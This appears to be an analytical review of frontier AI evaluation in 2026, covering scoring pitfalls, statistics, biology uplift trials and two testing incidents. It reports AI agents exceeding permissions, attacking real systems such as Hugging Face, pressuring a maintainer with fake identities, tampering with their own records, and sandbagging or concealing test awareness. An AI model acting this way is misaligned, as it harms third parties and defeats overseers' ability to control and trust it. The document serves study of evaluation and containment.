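| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | A difference in set-up looks like a difference between models |
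| The safeguards are good enough | The strongest attack that the relevant adversary could credibly mount | The safeguards look stronger than they are |

METR's time horizon is mainly a tool for comparing models, so METR keeps its tasks, scoring and harnesses the same across the models it reports together. When METR updated its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models themselves had not changed. METR re-tested models on the new suite, but a comparison between one model's new figure and another's old figure would partly reflect the difference between the suites.

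The same stability makes the time horizon less suitable for showing that a model is below a dangerous level, because a standard harness may leave out something that a particular model needs and that an attacker could add.

An evaluator testing safeguards has to decide what kind of attacker to simulate. UK AISI's specialists found a way around GPT-5.5's protections against harmful hacking requests that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. If they had tried only simple prompts, they could have claimed at most that the safeguards resist simple prompts. OpenAI correctly adds that a test can also overstate a problem by giving attackers an unrealistically large budget, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

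### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

Automatic scorers count refusals as failures. SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, but did better than the other models on the questions they answered. Suppose a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and gets 32 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 32%, while its score on the questions it answered is 80%. The second figure is a better estimate of how it would have scored without refusals only if the refused questions were about as hard as the rest. Without that assumption, its score could have been anywhere from 32% to 92%.

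The better solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and UK AISI tested the later Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. Only the developer can give an evaluator this access, unless the model's weights are public.

Contamination raises scores. If the tasks or their answers were in the training data, the model may be recalling answers instead of solving the tasks, and a model with internet access can sometimes look the answers up. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Private tasks also need protection, so when METR tests an open model, it looks for a hosting company that keeps no record of what passes through its servers.

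Broken tasks can make a score too low or too high. A missing file or a wrong answer key makes a good model fail. UK AISI accidentally made one hacking task impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off one of the institute's security alerts. By contrast, a set-up error on Zero Energy, the range that both Astra models later solved, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

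Reading the transcripts is again the remedy for most of these faults. In one case study, UK AISI read 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and errors in how the models used their tools, which a table of scores would not have shown.

### Did GPT-5.5 hold back?

Sandbagging is harder to find, because a model that fails on purpose can leave a transcript that looks like an honest failure. It usually occurs alongside evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models are increasingly able to detect tests, which lets some of them adjust their answers to look less dangerous.

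Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when the context indicated that high scores might lead the developer to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. The test can also give the opposite result, since Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 did sandbag to keep its capabilities.

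But Apollo also read GPT-5.5's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples with this incentive it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. The figure was 0% in the comparison samples, so something about the incentive seems to have made the model suspicious. It may have answered honestly because it realised that this was a test of its honesty.

If the 52% and the 99.6% describe the same samples, the model must have been at least 99% accurate in the samples where it showed no suspicion, even if all its mistakes fell there. The awareness Apollo detected therefore doesn't explain the good behaviour, though undetected awareness still might.

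That possibility matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which mentioned being in a test less often. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that this could mean either that the model is less aware of being tested or that "this awareness is less visible to evaluators." Forkast concludes that the model has learned to hide its awareness, citing the fact that it reasons more often than its predecessor did about how it will be graded. In its own summary, Apollo is more cautious and reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

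Applying Apollo's result to other tests also requires an inference. GPT-5.5's score of 99.6% shows that it didn't hold back on Apollo's questions. It is reasonable to infer that it didn't hold back on another organization's hacking test either, because most capability tests give a model less reason to underperform than Apollo's did. But a model may work out more about a test than its designers intended. In April, the AI Security Institute put an AI agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name despite the precautions.

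### Error bars

Even with every hazard under control, a score is only an estimate, because the tasks are a sample of all the tasks the evaluator could have chosen. Suppose a model solves 60 tasks out of 100, so *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 100. The standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, which makes it 60% ± 10 points.

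This formula treats the tasks as independent, and they often aren't. Ten tasks may all involve the same type of software flaw, so a model's success on them depends largely on whether it understands that flaw. Suppose the 100 tasks come in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two tasks in a family. If the tasks were independent, the variance of the total score would be 100 × *p*(1 − *p*). With the correlation, each pair of tasks in the same family adds 2 × 0.2 × *p*(1 − *p*). Each family has 45 pairs, so the 450 pairs in all ten families add 180 × *p*(1 − *p*).

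The variance is thus 2.8 times as large, which makes the standard error √2.8, or about 1.67, times as large and widens the interval to about ±16 points. The 100 tasks provide only as much information as 36 independent ones, and with just ten families, even ±16 is slightly too narrow. If a company's threshold were a score of 50%, the simple formula would put this model just above it with 95% confidence, but the corrected formula would not establish whether the model was above or below it.

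Repeating a task improves a measurement less than adding a new one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, the correlation between two runs of the same task would be about 0.67. METR's six runs of one task would then give about as much information about the model's general success rate as 1.4 runs on different tasks. More tasks would be better, but long ones are expensive to write because each takes experts days of paid work.

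An evaluator can compare two models more precisely by analysing their results task by task, which requires that both took the same test. Suppose a second model solves 70 of the same 100 tasks. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference is 10 ± 13 points, which could be chance. But if the second model solved 15 tasks that the first failed and failed 5 that the first solved, the task-by-task analysis narrows the interval to about ±8.5 points, and the second model is probably better. This again assumes that the tasks are independent.

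UK AISI has published tools for these problems, including HiBayES, a statistical framework for results with this layered structure, and optstop, which keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where it is low. These error bars don't cover the evaluator's own choices. METR's two intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol, 5 to 40 hours and 13 to 11,400 hours, come from the same runs under different rules for handling cheating.

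### Where later models stand

By December 2026, several newer models have followed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the tests that evaluators used on those two are nearing the limit of what they can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. In hacking, Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of the Zero Energy network took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Its 12 successes leave little doubt that it can beat that network, even allowing for the head start, but they are weak evidence about other networks.

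High scores can also overstate what a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Tests of how models behave can appear to contradict each other. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These findings can both be true because the tests put the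 model in different situations. Neither test measures whether a model stays within its permissions in general, so OpenAI's 0% would be a poor basis for assuming that GPT-6 Astra does.

UK AISI responded to the pace of change with guidance on 12 October. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it writes that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially as risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as addressing gaps that appear during training and evaluation. A test shortly before release can't close such gaps, however careful and statistically sound it is. UK AISI hopes to work out good practice with developers rather than impose requirements on them, and that practice could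 later feed into formal standards.

### What a report should disclose

OpenAI wants future standards for outside evaluation to require enough detail for decision-makers to judge a result. For models that work as agents, a report should cover:

- the claim, meaning whether the evaluator is comparing systems, estimating the limit of an ability or testing safeguards
- the tasks, in enough detail to show which skills or failures they test
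- the system, including the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost of a success where that applies
- the elicitation methods, and how close the test came to the broader claim
- the checks for cheating, awareness, contamination, refusals and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases changed the score

"The system" should mean the exact version. In UK AISI's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference could easily be chance, but the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, the industrial range that the earlier version had not solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

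The list has some holes. It doesn't ask for error bars or say how to treat related tasks. It makes everything subject to security and confidentiality, which are sometimes good reasons to withhold details and sometimes convenient ones. OpenAI also says that it has not tried to settle how outsiders should test a model's tendencies, so the guidance is least help with questions like the one about GPT-6 Astra. (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US government draft from January, covers automated benchmarks only.)

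OpenAI gains from high scores because they help sell its models. In July it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the official harness, and its launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives the 99.9% score. But OpenAI gains from low scores on dangerous abilities, since high ones could lead to restrictions on its models. It also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding product, and gives Codex as an example of a common harness for comparing different companies' models. Using Codex for such comparisons might favour the models OpenAI developed alongside it.

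Still, the advice is mostly sound. Much of it would make things harder for OpenAI, because stronger elicitation raises scores on dangerous abilities and stronger attacks expose weak safeguards. UK AISI reached the same conclusion about budgets from its own experiments, and METR's figures support the warning about reward hacking.

OpenAI's control over the conditions of testing is a bigger worry, and its list for evaluators doesn't include disclosing those conditions. OpenAI decides who sees a model's reasoning and who gets a version that doesn't refuse requests. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested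 on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

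## Laboratory trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

The tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 mostly measured what a model could do by itself. That makes sense for hacking, where a model can carry out the whole attack. In biology somebody still has to do the work by hand, so the security question is whether a person gets further with the model than without it.

Written biology tests can't show whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They used to be useful for ruling out danger, since a model that knew less than a biologist was unlikely to turn a novice into one. That stopped working in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as a researcher who worked on the largest laboratory trial writes for METR (2026). Now even models that anyone can download pass such tests easily. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*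 (2026) compares 13 of them on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens. All scored between 48% and 61%, against an expert reference score of 31%.

But a model that answers an expert's question well may be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. Exam questions are also more clear-cut than laboratory work. OpenAI warns in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, that tests built on images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, with its failed experiments and conflicting observations.

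### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit the kind of people they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups, one with AI and the internet and one with the internet alone. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is probably the reason. The comparison group needs the internet because much of what a novice gets from a model is already online.

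The people who score the work should not know which group it came from. Researchers should also choose the main outcome measure before the trial, because with a dozen independent measurements and the usual 5% significance level, a trial has a 46% chance of producing at least one "significant" result even if the model doesn't help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) even avoids "uplift" as its main term, because the word implies that AI helps.

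### The Active Site trial

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest randomised trial of novices in a physical laboratory from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, so not all of them were new to biology.

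Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that resembled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

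Participants handed in samples under secret codes, and couriers mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task after the study had ended, but these steps protected the result because the researchers didn't yet know which group the change would favour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, paid for part of the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

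The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who did not have AI (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the result is consistent with AI having any effect from lowering that rate to under 2% to raising it to about 17%.

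The secondary results lean towards AI helping. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement from AI, and did not correct for testing several tasks. A two-sided test would have doubled the second P-value to about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

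The AI group also led at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Participants had to pass each step to reach the next, so a few people who started well can produce a lead at many steps, which makes this weaker evidence than leads at 21 independent steps would be. An analysis of all five tasks combined, which the researchers had not planned in advance, estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little, but the trial does not show whether they helped anyone finish.

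That was less than most specialists expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. After they saw the result and each other's forecasts, the range of their biological risk estimates narrowed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

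### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 10% succeed with AI. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference (a "power" of 80%) at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

people, or 435 with a slightly more exact formula. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket reflects how much chance alone moves the two success rates. The difference between the rates enters squared, which is why small effects are so expensive to find. Two groups of 435 make 870 people, nearly six times as many as Active Site had. A one-sided test like Active Site's would still need about 340 in each group.

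Larger effects are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 140 people per group, and a rise to 20% takes about 75, almost exactly the size of Active Site's groups. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks were much harder than their pilot work suggested. Given the internet group's actual rate, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore decent evidence against a dramatic effect but poor evidence against a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

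Smaller trials can miss even large effects. With two groups of ten, if nobody in one group succeeds, at least five people in the other must succeed for the difference to be significant on a standard two-sided test. Earlier laboratory pilots had ten or fewer participants, including the one at Los Alamos National Laboratory that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes.

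Researchers can get more statistical power from the same number of participants by measuring partial progress, which is more common than completion. But a novice who gets halfway has not made anything, so partial progress is a less direct measure of the danger.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis of the Active Site result by SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had given a lot of wrong advice. Many people read the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people get from practice and can't pick up from text. If that alone explained the result, better models would change little.

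A later analysis examined a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and, according to their notebooks, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces with a suitable method, and 12 successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

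The 41% may overestimate what better advice would achieve, since people who chose correctly despite bad advice were perhaps more able to begin with. If that rate applied to all 60 people who requested materials, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

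A trial this slow produces results about models that are no longer the newest. Developers released four frontier models while Active Site's trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. According to the METR essay, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Because no developer will hold back every release for months, the essay proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still predictive. Much of the cost is fixed, so testing several models in one trial is relatively cheap.

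### Trials with written plans and computer tasks

Trials without a laboratory are faster, and some have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices working on computers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with internet search alone. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, reports that refusals did not seem to keep participants from most of the relevant information.

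The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with the internet group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). When success is fairly common, an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% in the AI group, which is 2.7 times as high. The effect is still large, and it is compatible with Active Site's result because writing a protocol is a different task from carrying it out.

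The institute also has evidence from real laboratories. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's statement that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model. But some novices in Active Site's trial succeeded without one, so the statement shows little about how much AI helps unless the institute also publishes results for a comparison group.

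Amazon's trial is the largest of the planning studies and found the smallest benefit from AI in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. One group used an unreleased model from the start, one had only the internet, and one made a plan with the internet and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

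To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10% of the scoring range, and appear both in plans people wrote from scratch and in plans they revised. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Requiring all three conditions makes false positives unlikely, but each added condition makes a real effect easier to miss, so the biology result rules out less than the size of the trial suggests.

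Reflection AI's trial of Beam, its first openly downloadable model, provides much weaker evidence. Ten people without a science background spent five hours planning with Beam, and ten others used the Chinese model Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Beam's users averaged 0.4 points. Kimi K3's averaged 6.6, mostly because one of them scored 56. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference not statistically significant, but still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

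The trial had no group with the internet alone, so it could not show whether the models helped novices more than the internet would have. The many scores of zero suggest that neither model quickly makes a typical novice competent. But one high scorer in ten is compatible with a true share of high scorers anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, and for the risk of terrorism, high scorers matter more than the average.

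### What the trials leave out

Active Site used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that no one could combine them into anything dangerous. The researchers also supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so a novice who passed all five would still be a long way from completing a real project alone. The simplification can also hide uplift, because AI might help novices find equipment and organise the work, which participants never had to do.

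It may also be more useful to study people with some training than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training could gain more from AI, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also need less help to become dangerous. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 without it, although none of their plans was fully workable. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with experts, who are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

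Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. The UK institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. The company that wrote the scoring rubric for Reflection left out several key items so that the rubric itself would not be dangerous. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from reproducing the scores, and it means that a plan could do well on Reflection's rubric and still lack something essential.

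### Deciding on safeguards without a clear answer

Developers have had to decide on safeguards before the evidence was conclusive. In May 2025, a month before Active Site's trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters for dangerous biology requests and tighter security for the model's weights. In a small trial by Anthropic, people who planned with the model had scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic added the protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's capability threshold for biological weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm.

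Active Site gave its participants Opus 4, among other models, and found no significant effect on the main outcome. This doesn't show that Anthropic's decision was wrong, because the trial's interval includes a 2.6-fold increase in completion, and the decision mainly led to some extra computing and some refusals of legitimate questions. A company can loosen a filter in an afternoon, while building a good one probably takes months. The METR essay therefore argues that developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

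Amazon used its trial more directly, training the model not to give the kinds of radiological help that the trial had exposed and updating its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon repeated the test.

Reflection took the opposite course with Beam and released the weights. It asks whether a model adds risk beyond comparable open models, and it rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" partly because of the 20-person trial. Under this approach, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could add a lot of risk without any one of them failing the test. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, more than 11 of the 12 other models, but anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. The METR essay accepts a few months of uncertainty between trials only if the developer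 can still tighten its safeguards afterwards. Reflection will not be able to recall downloaded copies of Beam if a larger trial next year finds that it helps novices.

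## Two testing incidents in July 2026: safe test conditions and independent investigation

Active Site protected the public by giving its novices harmless materials. A hacking test is harder to make safe, because the model does the work itself and may be connected to real networks. In July 2026, AI agents in two tests, one run by UK AISI and the other by OpenAI, took action against real people and organisations.

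### The UK institute's test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which the institute tested seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The test conditions differed from those of ordinary users in two ways. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block harmful hacking.

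In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

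Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, so these percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would behave this way. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. UK AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained effort.

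UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. The team caught the transfers through general security monitoring, since the institute had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. OpenAI says the institute told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of this required an escape. It told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not say when the agents understood that they were dealing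 with real people. Its October follow-up on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack treats the incident as an alignment failure in the model as well as a failure of the test.

### Why a better measurement can be more dangerous

UK AISI had good reasons for giving the model internet access and turning off its filters, though both choices were risky, since a model may otherwise score below its real ability. The hard tasks and large budgets that reveal a model's limits also seem to encourage bad behaviour. OpenAI found that, in the Hugging Face incident, its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and tokens to spend on a task that may have been impossible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

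More test runs give a more precise result, but they also make an incident more likely unless the test environment can contain the model's actions. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is at most 1%, an evaluator needs 299 runs without a success. If the model also has a 1% chance per run of doing something harmful outside the test, and the runs are independent, those 299 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one such action.

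Some precautions reduce realism little or not at all. Monitoring a run doesn't change the task's difficulty if the monitor intervenes only when the agent leaves the test's scope. Fixing an impossible task improves the measurement and makes the test safer. Restricting internet access reduces realism more, because an agent may need a tool or information that the restrictions block. Evaluators can also use simulated people and companies, as UK AISI did in its September test of GPT-6 Astra, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

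UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation could resume, following three changes:

- **Internet access:** the institute tightened its network controls, and staff must now justify giving agents a connection, which used to be the default in this kind of test.
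- **Monitoring:** it introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the scope of a test.
- **Design:** it reassessed its evaluations and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and planned extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, and more remains to be done. A week earlier, Kelly (2026) had reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute's access to new models was also in doubt.

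### A standard for containing a test

Like the British test, a hacking test run by the security company Irregular went wrong. Irregular meant to run it without an internet connection and told OpenAI's models that they had none, but a configuration error connected them. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, which a model then broke into. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to a human oversight. According to OpenAI, the models were running with reduced safeguards, as in the British test, but this time their internet access was accidental.

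Such failures can also stop outside testing. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after disclosing three incidents in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). An evaluator that can't contain a model therefore endangers the public through both the test itself and the gap in testing that follows.

In November, the Australian government published guidance for tests in which agents can use networks, credentials or other tools, or have reduced safeguards. *Securing AI testing environments* advises evaluators to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, to limit its permissions and to use short-lived credentials. It warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. UK AISI likewise wrote after its own incident that containment "should not depend on the model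 choosing not to test its boundaries".

Together with the details of the incidents, this advice suggests a minimum standard for dangerous tests:

- The environment limits the damage even if the agent ignores its instructions.
- The evaluator justifies internet access and disabled safeguards separately for each test, and considers the risk of combining them.
- Somebody can see what the agents are doing during the run and stop them, and has rehearsed the shutdown.
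- Before the test, the evaluator checks that the task is solvable and that every target belongs to the test.
- Agents in separate runs can't communicate or reuse each other's work, which would also distort the scores.
- The evaluator and developer agree who must hear about an incident, and how soon.

Small evaluators may find this hard to afford. UK AISI could call on a national cyber security agency, while a nonprofit has to build or buy the same expertise. According to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), METR disclosed in August that a thief had used a stolen key to spend about $600,000 in credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. A bug in METR's public transcript viewer had also exposed unpublished evaluation data.

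Developers could impose a standard through their contracts with evaluators. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets conditions for stopping a test. Evaluators need such rules, but a developer that writes them also gains more control over how outsiders test its models. UK AISI could write the rules more neutrally, although it says it is not seeking to make requirements mandatory for developers.

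### Who investigated OpenAI, and on what terms

In the second incident, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark joined a coordinated attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behavior.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the investigation and describe its terms unusually fully in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for six days in all. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

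OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

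As a result, the investigators could explain much of what the agents did but little of what the company did. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that OpenAI missed warning signs going back to late May. It was also slow to recognise the attack. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and only on 20 July found evidence that its own agents were responsible. In its internal report, which covers these events, OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

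OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. Readers can't check this, but they can at least learn from the statement whether the investigators objected.

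OpenAI's report also omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents, as Forlini notes. Faulty prompts and missing instructions about the internet may both have contributed to the British incident. Without OpenAI's prompt, outsiders can't tell whether the company made similar mistakes.

### What six days could establish

The investigation changed the public account of the attack. Early reports said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, since they could already produce the answers but expected to fail because they had obtained them improperly. A company that believed the first explanation might only have protected its answer keys better, which would not have removed the motive.

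The investigators obtained much stronger evidence by returning to the premises. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. To test whether the final set was complete, they picked 100 messages between agents at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though it lacked some of those agents' activity. OpenAI had also supplied the messages used for this check, so the check could not reveal activity missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

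The investigators had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't test how it would behave in new situations. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers as well. Some agents had also tampered with their own records. All the successful tampering the investigators found was small in scale and obvious, but they couldn't rule out that they had missed some.

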